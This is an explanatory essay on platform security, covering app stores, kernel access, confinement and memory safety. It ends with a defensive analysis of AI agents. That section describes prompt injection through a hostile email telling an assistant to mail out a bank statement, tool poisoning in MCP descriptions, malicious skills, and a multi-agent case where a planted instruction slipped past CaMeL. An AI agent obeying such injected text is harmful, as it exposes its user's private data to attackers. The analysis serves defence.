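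A company that defends a closed platform by saying that vetting apps protects users has to explain why it rejects one risk while accepting similar ones. Apple, for example, has to explain why a program from a website is acceptable on a Mac but not on an iPhone. There may be a good answer, perhaps that people carry their phones everywhere and pay for things with them, but it would depend on priorities as well as technology. Apple has also cited security as a reason for requiring apps to use its own payment system for digital goods. Its rules for physical goods are different, although card details need the same protection in both cases.

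Landis and colleagues propose four questions for examining such disputes:

1. How does interoperability conflict with the company's financial interests?
2. How does the security argument serve those interests?
3. What would the company have to change?
4. How does security compete with other goals before and after the change?

Apple has a clear conflict of interest over iPhone app stores, because it has generally taken up to 30% of app purchases and rival stores threaten that income. Reviewing apps keeps out malware, but it also lets Apple decide which businesses reach iPhone owners and what those businesses pay. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the fees match the cost of the reviews. The technical changes needed to allow rival stores are fairly small, since Apple already reviewed apps and mainly had to let other stores install them.

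Apple itself decided that apps from other sources need to meet only some of the App Store's rules. Its fees could also work against security. Landis and colleagues describe a charge of €0.50 for each user's first install of the year, after the first million such installs, with updates counting as installs. A developer that sent a security fix to three million users at the start of a new year could owe €1 million, which it could avoid by not sending the fix.

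Other app stores may still pose a security risk. Google told the US Supreme Court that they "might be full of harmful content", and Landis and colleagues agree that they may contain a lot of malware, but deny that regulators must therefore give up. Regulators can require partial openness. Japan, for example, requires smartphone platforms to allow other stores but does not require them to allow direct downloads from websites, partly for safety. Platform makers could also share what they learn about bad apps with other stores. Google resisted a US proposal that it share its app catalogue, arguing in part that rivals would benefit from its vetting for free.

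Android developer verification raises the same questions. Google has a reason to keep malware off phones whichever store it comes from, and registration costs developers much less than Apple's fees. But the scheme also gives Google influence over developers who distribute only through its competitors. An independent body could keep the register instead, though it would still need Google to enforce its decisions on phones.

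### CrowdStrike and access to the Windows kernel

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed after the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update. The airline Delta canceled almost 5,000 flights, and the Internet Governance Project (2024) cites an estimate of $5 billion in total damage. Fortune (2024) reports that there was no attacker, so this was unreliability rather than fragility. But an attacker who gained control of CrowdStrike's updates might have done at least as much harm.

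Part of CrowdStrike's product ran in the Windows **kernel**, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. Security companies want their software there because it can monitor every program, start early and resist malware that tries to switch it off. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but an error in the kernel can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike's code expected 21 values and received 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and people had to repair them by hand.

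Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's kernel program but not the update, which was a data file that the program read. A signature on a program does little to control its behaviour if the maker can change that behaviour every day with new data.

Microsoft told the *Wall Street Journal* that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission legally prevented it from walling off Windows as Apple does its own system. *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown* quotes the claim that Microsoft had agreed to give security companies "the same level of access to Windows that Microsoft gets". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's EU agreement means it will be hard to avoid CrowdStrike-like calamities* also concluded that Microsoft could not legally restrict kernel access.

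The agreement itself is narrower. In its undertaking to the Commission, Microsoft (2009) promised to let other companies' security products use the same Windows interfaces as its own. The undertaking did not mention the kernel. If Microsoft's security products used the kernel through such an interface, rivals could use that interface too. But the promise did not require Microsoft to keep its own products in the kernel, and it could have moved all security products out together. Microsoft could also decline to publish an interface if doing so would create a security risk, provided that it still gave security companies access on fair terms.

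Microsoft could also have ended the undertaking from December 2019 by giving a year's notice, and so been free of it more than four years before the outage. Ending it might have carried a legal risk, because the Commission had said it would consider the undertaking's effects in a competition investigation that was still open, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Beefs Up Interoperability Agreements* (2009). Microsoft's claim is therefore right about equal access, but wrong if it means that Europe required kernel access for outsiders whatever Microsoft did with its own products.

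In 2019 Apple began gradually moving third-party security products out of the Mac's kernel and into the part of the system where ordinary programs run. A faulty product there is much less likely to stop the whole machine, but it could still block programs that people need. MacRumors' *Microsoft Blames European Commission for Major Worldwide Outage* (2024) therefore goes too far in saying that Macs cannot suffer a similar failure.

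In Landis and colleagues' terms, kernel access for security products is a hybrid concern. Microsoft has to build a safer interface and decide who may use it, but it also sells security products that compete with CrowdStrike's. If Microsoft closed the kernel only to other companies, its own products could detect attacks that rival products missed. Moving all security products out of the kernel, including Microsoft's, would remove that advantage, but some might then be less able to detect malware that had reached the kernel.

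In 2025 Microsoft began giving selected security companies a preview of interfaces that let their products run outside the Windows kernel. It also required partners in its antivirus programme to release updates gradually and watch for problems. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A new Windows feature can also download a repair to a PC that fails to start. Gradual releases and automatic repairs would have reduced the damage even with CrowdStrike's software still running in the kernel.

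## Confinement: keeping a platform open while limiting the damage

Moving security products out of the Windows kernel lets customers still choose whose product to run but gives each product less power to crash the computer. **Confinement** extends that idea to all programs by limiting each program's authority, so that the computer's owner loses little if the program turns out to be hostile. It is the most serious challenge to premise 4, that no design keeps the benefits of openness without the added risk.

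### Two text editors

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out a rule they named least privilege, under which every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires.

Suppose Nadia has 40,000 files on her laptop and downloads a text editor written by a stranger. On a traditional PC, the editor runs with all her authority. When she clicks "Open", the editor reads her folders and shows her a list of files. It could also read the contents of those files and send them to its maker.

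A confined editor starts with no access to Nadia's files or the network. When she clicks "Open", the editor has the operating system show her a list of her files, which the editor itself cannot see. She picks the letter, and the operating system gives the editor that one file. Picking the file also grants permission, so she makes the same clicks as in an unconfined editor and sees no separate permission prompt.

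| What a hostile editor can do | Traditional | Confined |
|---|---|---|
| Read or ruin the letter | Yes | Yes |
| Read her tax returns | Yes | No |
| Infect her other programs | Yes | No |
| Send the letter to its maker | Yes | No |

Nobody has vetted the stranger's code in either case, and it can do any calculation. If Nadia opens 200 files in a year, a hostile confined editor can damage those 200, or 0.5% of the total, though they are probably the ones she needs most. Zittrain (2008), in *Stopping the Future of the Internet*, suggests that PCs keep a history of each document, as wikis do for their pages, which would let Nadia restore a ruined letter.

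Browsers already treat websites this way. A site with an upload button receives only the file that the visitor picks.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why a program should start with access to nothing, rather than to everything except a list of forbidden files. If a programmer forgets to grant something the editor needs, the editor stops working and somebody complains. A forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed, because the editor works perfectly without it.

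### Capabilities, sandboxes and virtual machines

A **capability** is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. More commonly, each file has a list of the people who may use it. The traditional editor runs in Nadia's name, so it passes every check she would. On a capability system, a program holds only the tickets it has been given, and the file picker gives the editor a ticket for one file.

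Taking access back is harder. If the operating system withdraws access to a file while the editor is using it, Nadia may lose work, but if it waits until the editor has finished, a hostile editor can keep its access by never finishing.

A **sandbox** restricts a program written for an ordinary operating system. A phone app, for example, gets a private folder and needs permission to use the camera. Makers can add sandboxes to an existing platform without redesigning it, but they have to find and guard every route out, and a large operating system has many.

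A **virtual machine** is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple version, in which the processor stores a starting address and a length for each program. With a start of 5,000 and a length of 1,000, a request for address 7,200 fails. Only a supervisor program can change the two numbers. Modern virtual machines also simulate disks and network cards, so they can run old programs unchanged. But if Nadia keeps 500 documents in the same virtual machine as a malicious text editor, the editor may be able to reach all of them.

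Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" more strictly, to mean that a borrowed program can use data but cannot release it. The confined editor meets this standard only while it has no network access. If its spelling checker runs on the maker's server, the editor has to send the letter there.

### Letting owners close their own machines

Some designs let owners decide when to give up openness. Zittrain proposed a PC with a keyboard switch between two modes. Red mode would run any software, while green mode would use a different operating system and different data, and might run only approved software. Nadia could keep her tax returns in green mode, try the stranger's editor in red mode, and reset red mode if something went wrong.

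He also listed the problems. Somebody has to decide which software is safe enough for green mode, and if users could do that well, they would hardly need two modes. Files that start in red mode may become important, and moving them to green mode can bring a virus in. An infected red machine can still send spam to everyone else. Internet providers might charge more to connect red machines, and employers might offer only green ones, which would leave new programs with a smaller audience.

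Zittrain's deepest objection to confinement is that people value PCs for their lack of walls. For example, they want an email program to have access to any document so they can attach it to a message. The file picker handles this case, because the email program needs only the document the user picks. But it doesn't help with a program that searches every document at once.

His switch never became standard on PCs, although Qubes OS, a system for people with unusual security needs, divides a computer into several colour-coded virtual machines. Phone makers have instead offered settings that restrict the riskiest functions. Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022, and Google added Advanced Protection to Android in 2025.

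| Function | Lockdown Mode | Advanced Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Message attachments | Blocks most types | No general block |
| Apps from outside approved stores | No additional ban | Blocks new installations |
| Websites | Restricts JavaScript and some other features | Turns off a feature that speeds up JavaScript |
| Old mobile networks | Turns off 2G and 3G | Turns off 2G |
| Incoming FaceTime calls | Blocks callers the owner has not recently called | Not applicable |

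Both modes reduce interoperability as well as flexibility. Apple described Lockdown Mode as protection for the "very few" users who worry about spyware (Fortune, 2022), and still recommends it mainly to people with good reason to think someone is targeting them individually. Apple has warned users in 110 countries about such spyware, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware*.

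The results for Apple's Lockdown Mode are encouraging so far. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) quotes an Apple spokesperson who said the company knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in this mode. Engadget's *iPhone Lockdown Mode* reports that researchers found the mode stopped Blastpass, a 2023 attack that used iMessage to install the Pegasus spyware.

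A record of no known successes is stronger evidence when there have been more attempts, but the number of attempts is not public. If 1,000 attempts had all failed, the true success rate would probably be below 0.3%. If there had been only ten, it could be as high as 26%, because ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Some successful attacks may also have escaped notice.

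In November 2026 the security company Calif released a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that it had broken into while Lockdown Mode was on. According to BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, the attack required someone to accept a malicious PDF through AirDrop, which sends files between nearby devices. Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video* reports that the phone stayed compromised after an update. Calif has not published its method, so outsiders cannot check it. The demonstration doesn't contradict Apple's statement about spyware, but it suggests that a skilled attacker can still break in through the functions the mode leaves on.

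There is much less public evidence about Advanced Protection's results. Owners of either phone can also weaken their protection for convenience. Lockdown Mode, for example, lets users exempt chosen contacts, apps and websites.

### Stronger foundations

The software that enforces a sandbox can itself have flaws, and a memory error in it may let a hostile program escape. Four technologies make such escapes harder.

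**Memory-safe languages** such as Rust prevent most memory errors. Google reported in November 2025 that these errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities. In about 5 million lines of Rust, it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's estimate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust code's age alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because although people have had less time to find its flaws, new code usually has more of them to find. Google also said that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Most of the extra work is therefore in rewriting old code.

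**Memory tagging** protects old code without a rewrite. The processor gives each block of memory a tag and puts a matching tag on the pointer (the stored address) that a program uses to reach it. If the tags differ, the program crashes. Arm's design has 16 tags, so a stray access has roughly a 1 in 16 chance of matching by luck, and the chance that two in a row both match is roughly 1 in 256. The tags use 4 bits for every 16 bytes, or about 3% extra memory.

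Apple built its version of memory tagging, Memory Integrity Enforcement, into the iPhone 17 in September 2025 and later into Macs with the M5 chip. Clubic's *Claude Mythos aide une équipe à casser la protection phare des Mac* (2026) reports Apple's claim that the protection defeated every publicly known exploit chain. In spring 2026, Calif bypassed it on an M5 Mac within a week of finding two flaws. Anthropic's Mythos model helped find the flaws and develop the attack, but human experts worked out how to get past the tagging.

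Clubic contrasts those few days with the five years Apple spent on the protection, but the comparison gives little indication of how many other flaws tagging has made useless. Calif's attack also required the attacker to already have an account on the Mac. According to IlSoftware.it's *Pubblicato il primo exploit kernel per chip Apple M5*, the team itself thinks Apple meant tagging to make attacks harder, not impossible. In October, Calif's *iPhone* (2026) showed several attacks on iPhones, again without details. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that researchers had got past the protection on iPhones too, and that Apple responded with an update.

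**CHERI**, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, turns each pointer into a capability. It stores limits with every pointer, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's simple machine had one start and one length for a whole program. If a program sets aside 16 bytes for a name, the processor blocks any attempt to write a seventeenth through that pointer. This protection doesn't depend on chance, but stopping a program from reusing memory it has already given up takes extra software.

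In a 2021 trial, researchers adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software to CHERI by changing roughly 1,600 of them (0.026%). They judged that CHERI would have blocked about 74% of the past vulnerabilities they reviewed. CHERI doubles the size of pointers, which uses more memory and slows some programs. Researchers have proved that programs cannot forge capabilities under the rules of Arm's prototype, Morello, but the proof covers the design, not each manufactured chip. In 2026, ordinary phones and PCs still did not use CHERI.

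**seL4** is a very small kernel that keeps programs apart and controls access through capabilities. In 2009 its developers completed a mathematical proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C did what the specification required. Later proofs covered how it isolates programs from one another. The proof doesn't slow the kernel down, but the original work took about 20 person-years. Linux passed 40 million lines in early 2025, although much of that is device drivers, which seL4 leaves outside the kernel.

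In a test for DARPA, attackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break out through seL4. The proof applies only if the hardware works as described. It also doesn't cover whether somebody has given a program too much authority, so seL4 would enforce a rule that let Nadia's editor read everything.

### Where confinement leaks

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be so easy that people would use it correctly out of habit. Permission requests often don't meet that standard. In 2012, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an Android app. In a survey, 3% of respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Android later began asking for permissions when an app first needed them, which gives people more context.

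A file picker doesn't need a separate permission request because the user grants access by choosing a file. A screen reader can't work this way, since it needs to read whatever is on the screen and press buttons in other apps. Malicious Android apps often ask for the same access to steal from banking apps, and a user who grants it without understanding the request can expose most of what the sandbox protected.

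A trusted program can also misuse its authority for somebody else. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that could write to a system folder containing its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user asked it to save some output under the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. Hardy named this the confused deputy problem.

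Capabilities prevent this mistake because the user would have to supply a ticket for the output file and would not have one for the billing records. Capabilities help less when a program needs broad authority to do its job. If an attacker tampers with a backup archive, the backup program may use its legitimate access to replace good files with bad ones.

Programs that share hardware can leak information without requesting any access. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but may leave traces of the work in its fast memory. Another program can detect those traces by timing its own reads. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, used such traces to get around the barriers between programs. Google responded by running different websites in separate processes in Chrome, which increased memory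 use by about 10–13%.

In 2024, researchers used a similar method to discover memory tags on a Pixel 8 phone, so an attacker would not have to guess them. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a hostile virtual machine could read secrets from the software hosting it on several AMD and older Intel processors. seL4's isolation proofs do not cover leaks through timing. Separate computers would stop most of these leaks, but they would again need a connection to share anything.

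Old programs can be hard to confine. An editor from 2005 may have been written to open every image that a document mentions, or to save temporary files in any folder. The owner can run it in a virtual machine with copies of the files, or give it an exception to the restrictions. Exceptions tend to accumulate, because users notice when a program lacks access but rarely when it has too much.

Even so, a few exceptions don't undo all the protection. Suppose Nadia has 30 programs, each with an independent 1% chance of turning hostile in a year. If all of them can read every file, the chance that at least one program with full access turns hostile that year is 26%. If only two old programs have full access, the chance is 2%.

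### How much of premise 4 survives

The premise is still literally true, because the confined editor can ruin Nadia's letter, and a laptop with the same protections but no outside programs would avoid even that risk. But the premise does not account for the size of the loss. The risk of losing one letter, which she can restore from a backup, is not much of a reason to close a platform, while the risk of having 40,000 files stolen is.

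Confinement helps less with the risks of interoperability and backward compatibility. A phone can decode a stranger's photo in a sandbox, but it cannot confine an app on a friend's phone that stores messages carelessly. Running NTLM, an older Windows authentication protocol, in a virtual machine would not stop other computers from accepting a stolen password hash.

The premise is strongest for programs that need broad access to be useful, such as backup tools and screen readers. A platform could let anyone's confined programs run freely and vet only the programs that ask for broad access. That would preserve most of its flexibility, but the makers of those tools would need a gatekeeper's approval, and users would still have to trust the tools.

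## AI agents: a platform that takes instructions from text

Backup programs and screen readers are hard to confine because they need broad access to do their jobs. The same is true of an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer. People want an agent to read their email, search their files and book their travel. Unlike those programs, an agent may also take instructions from anything it reads.

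### An assistant that reads a hostile email

Suppose Nadia, who downloaded the stranger's text editor, now gives an AI assistant access to her mailbox and asks it to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant's software combines its developer's instructions, Nadia's request and the messages into one long text. The model continues that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of its output is for Nadia to read, and the rest is in a format that the software treats as a command, such as "send this file to this address".

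One of the messages comes from a stranger. It contains an instruction, below an ordinary greeting, to find Nadia's latest bank statement and send it to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, it writes the two commands and the software carries them out. This is **prompt injection**, in which an AI system treats text it reads as an instruction from its user.

The stranger needed no password or programming error, because the mail server delivered the message, the software ran the commands it received, and Nadia had given the assistant permission to read and send mail. The Melissa virus also combined two useful features in this way, but its author had to write a program in Word's macro language, while Nadia's attacker only had to write instructions in English.

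A language model is therefore an extremely flexible platform. One of Cohen's three conditions for a virus to spread was a computer that can treat information as a program, and a model connected to tools can do this with almost any text in almost any language. If the injected text also made the assistant copy it into outgoing mail, and the recipients had similar assistants, the other two conditions would also hold and the infection could spread from mailbox to mailbox.

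A precise grammar, which language-theoretic security recommends for other input formats, doesn't help here. "Please send the March statement to my accountant" is an instruction when Nadia types it, but data when it appears in a message she wants summarised. Because the words are identical, a parser can't distinguish the two cases without information about who wrote them.

### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

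Web programmers once had a problem that looks very similar. A shop's website might look up a customer by taking the name a visitor typed and inserting it into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. If the visitor typed a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the database treated the quotation mark as the end of the name and ran the rest as a command. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the database a command with a gap for the name, and sending the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so nothing in the name can change what the command does.

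In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can label emails as data, or train the model to prioritise its user's instructions. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither creates a firm boundary between instructions and data inside the model. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

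David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler that overwrote the billing records. Hardy's problem could be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can use all of its tools, and should limit those tools with ordinary software. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. The stranger can't open Nadia's bank statements, so an assistant reading the stranger's message shouldn't be able to either. This rule stops the attack, but it also stops the assistant from answering her accountant's email with the statement he needs.

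SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many unprotected websites, and developers spent years fixing them. The NCSC worries that companies are now adding language models to most applications, also without protection. This is a forecast, and the claim that models do not keep instructions and data apart is a judgement about current designs. A different kind of model might one day do so.

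### Connecting agents to strangers' tools

Agents become much more useful when they work with other people's software. If 20 agents each needed a separate connection to each of 500 tools, programmers would have to write 10,000 connections. With a common protocol, each agent and each tool needs only one, for a total of 520. Anthropic introduced such a protocol, the **Model Context Protocol** (MCP), in late 2024, and the other major model providers adopted it. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server, though it may run on the user's own computer.

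An MCP server exposes the user to attack in two ways. Its code, like any other program, may run with access to the user's files and passwords. It also supplies a written description of each tool, which the agent's software adds to the text the model reads. An attacker can put instructions for the model in a description, which is known as tool poisoning. Because the model reads the descriptions to choose a tool, a poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never uses it.

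Skills are simpler still. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, such as preparing an invoice. People share skills in public collections. A malicious skill is harder to guard against than a malicious email, because the user wants the agent to obey the skill. Keeping instructions apart from data doesn't help when the attacker's text arrives as instructions, so somebody has to check a skill before it is installed.

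Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole public MCP registry in August 2026. A scanner searched the code of 14,353 of the 21,643 listed servers for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. It flagged a serious problem in 11.1% of the servers, but when Kraishan checked a sample of the findings by hand, only 56% were correct. The most common serious problem was accepting connections without checking who is calling. The scanner flagged this in 9.57% of servers, and 30 of the 42 examples checked were real, which suggests a true figure of about 6.8%. Correcting every category in this way lowered the share of servers with a serious problem to roughly 7.6%. Kraishan cites an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 servers.

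About one server in thirteen is a lot for programs that may handle a user's passwords. Better checking at installation also wouldn't catch later changes to a server. In the census, 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had kept the same name while their description or destination changed. Many of these changes are probably harmless, since rewording a description counts as one. But 370 servers had moved to a different host, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed a server when this happens. Someone who carefully checked a server in March could be sending data to another machine in June.

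The registry also doesn't record what each tool does, so nobody can detect a change in a tool by comparing two versions there. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding. The changes may not have caused the weaknesses, since older and larger projects also tended to have more findings. More popular servers were not reliably safer.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested running servers instead of reading their code. An audit of 414 servers on the public Internet in July 2026 found 68 flaws worth reporting. About 92% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program limited access. Across a wider group of 640 servers, Padilla found 687 tools that let a caller run system commands with no access controls. OAuth matters much more for these tools than for a server that gives out weather forecasts, which may not need it. Some 42%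 of the servers disappeared within three days, which leaves little time to review them.

MCP also has a backward compatibility problem, because in less than a year it acquired an installed base that slowed its upgrades. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covered 8,401 projects, over half of them abandoned or of little value. Many client programs still used a deprecated method of carrying messages, and only 27.9% had adopted its replacement.

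This is not yet a downgrade attack, because that also requires an attacker who can make somebody use the old mode. A closer counterpart would be an attack on a service that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, if the small model follows injected instructions more often. An attacker who could make a hostile message look easy could get it sent to the small model, much as the POODLE attack forced browsers back to SSL 3.0. The analogy is reasonable, but the MCP figures are not evidence for it.

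### Fixing the plan before reading the data

If a model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, a designer can still limit the harm from following the wrong ones. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with serious consequences.

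| Design | How it works | What it gives up, or what an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't do anything that depends on what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before reading any outside data | Hostile data can still change what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile file can get itself counted as an invoice |
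| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside data, and another reads it but has no tools | Hostile data can still distort the second model's answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, and ordinary software runs it | As with the dual model, and the program can't adapt to surprises |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The model can't refer back to the request |

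The best-known version of "code, then execute" is CaMeL, developed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its design. Suppose Nadia asks for today's schedule to go to her boss:

1. A planning model sees her request and the list of tools, but none of her data. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has the entries tidied up, and emails the result to her boss.
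2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the calendar entries under a label, so the planning model never reads them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, turns the entries into readable text.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks where its contents came from and whether Nadia's rules allow that data to go to that recipient.

CaMeL fixes the command before the data arrives, much like a parameterised query. A hostile calendar entry can therefore change the wording of the email, but it can't add a second recipient. So the comparison with SQL is misleading for the model itself but works quite well for the software around it.

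*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why a sandbox alone would protect less than CaMeL does. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin of the data instead of giving the whole program one set of permissions.

CaMeL's protection rules out some useful tasks. If Nadia asks her assistant to do whatever her landlord's latest email requests, the plan has to depend on the email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on today's models can offer reliable guarantees, and all six designs work by preventing the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. This supports premise 4 more strongly than the case of Nadia's text editor, which lost no useful function when the operating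 system confined it.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent coordinated two others, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

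McCullough's two machines failed in a similar way, since each met its security requirement alone but the two together did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix the fault by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. Both agents have to support these channels, which is straightforward within one company but harder between two.

### What the protection costs

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as banking and office work, with instructions planted in some of the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *Kairos* (2026), which also proposes a rival to CaMeL, found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. It left CaMeL out of a second test with more open-ended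 tasks because CaMeL fixes its program before it starts.

Peters-Gill and colleagues are more favourable to CaMeL. In their tests with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without it and 0.2% with it on each agent, and their two-channel version brought the rate to zero. The agents completed fewer tasks with the protection, but the loss was smaller with more capable models and modest with the strongest.

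Part of the disagreement may come from the settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the rules about where data may go, leaving only the fixed plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) suggests that those rules reduce task completion more than the plan does. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with the rules on and roughly twice as many with them off, about the same as the paper's own system. A similar system called TypeGuard fell from 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks to 8 when its designers turned on comparable rules, and they concluded that many of the tasks needed data to go where no secure rule would allow. Letting a person or a separate check approve particular pieces of data recovers many of the lost tasks but gives an attacker slightly more opportunity.

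Better models write better programs, so they should make planning ahead less of a drawback. But they can't do much about a task that breaks the rules no matter how well the agent plans it.

Less demanding defences don't change the agent's design. *The Same Zero* (2026) compared several on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 attacks on each and DeepSeek-chat as the agent's model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
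|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Firmer instructions to the model | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| The paper's own design, which checks the agent's actions | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Turning off tools the task seems not to need | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The paper also reports a gap in its own check. The check looked for a message's destination in fields with names such as "recipient", but AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". A check that followed Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to forbid everything by default would have blocked the unfamiliar fields and so failed safely.

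Sending email is almost free, so an attacker can make many attempts even if only 0.5% succeed. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 hostile messages has a 39% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). With no defence, the success rate per attempt is 4.3% and the chance rises to 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will have a higher chance than these estimates.

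A defence's score also depends heavily on the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested existing defences on harder and more open-ended tasks. Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injection, had let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and completed about 80% of the tasks. On AgentDyn it let through 9.0% and completed 53.4%. Both benchmarks use attacks written in advance. Testers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, so a low score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

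Another common protection is to ask the user to approve risky actions. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that developers use approval prompts, lists of permitted actions, and logs. Logs help only after an attack, while prompts can stop one. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, which matches the Android permission studies. Nadia would probably notice a request to email her bank statement to a stranger, but she might miss it if it were the fortieth request of the day.

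### The EU's decision on Android and rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to Android that its own assistant, Gemini, has. The order applies the Digital Markets Act, the law that also requires WhatsApp to connect to other services. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, it covers 11 features, which let an assistant start from a button or a spoken phrase, learn what the user is doing, act in other apps, and use the phone's hardware and built-in models. Most of the important features are currently available almost exclusively to Gemini.

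Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, argued for opening Android while the measures were still a draft. Most people carry one phone, so a company that controls the phone's operating system can hold back a better assistant by giving it worse access. Google secured its position in search partly by paying to be the default, and regulators tried for more than a decade to undo the results, largely without success, so she would rather prevent a monopoly in assistants.

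The final decision allows Google to restrict five of the features to assistants that pass a certification.

| Restricted feature | What it lets an assistant do |
|---|---|
| Centralised access to app data | Read data that apps keep on the phone, if the apps and the user agree to share it |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to make suggestions without being asked |
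| Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in the background as a person would, for example to order groceries |
| System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth |

These features combine the ability to read other people's text with the ability to act for the user, which is what made Nadia's mailbox assistant dangerous. The continuous stream from the microphone, camera and screen is not on the restricted list, but assistants need the user's consent to receive it.

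Accounts differ on the number of features and the start date. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12 features because it lists integration with Google's own services separately, while the European Commission includes access to Gmail, Maps and similar apps under structured integration. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will benefit from July 2027, but Google must meet the requirement in the next major version of Android, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once.

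Certification departs from the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which dealt with connected devices made by other companies. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission wrote in that decision that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper", and that a company can't exclude others merely because it doesn't trust them. Google, by contrast, will write the certification terms, approve the outside bodies that apply them, and choose who hears appeals. It may also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. The Commission can comment on Google's draft terms, which are due by 1 February 2027. Applications open on 1 May, and each assessment must finish within four weeks.

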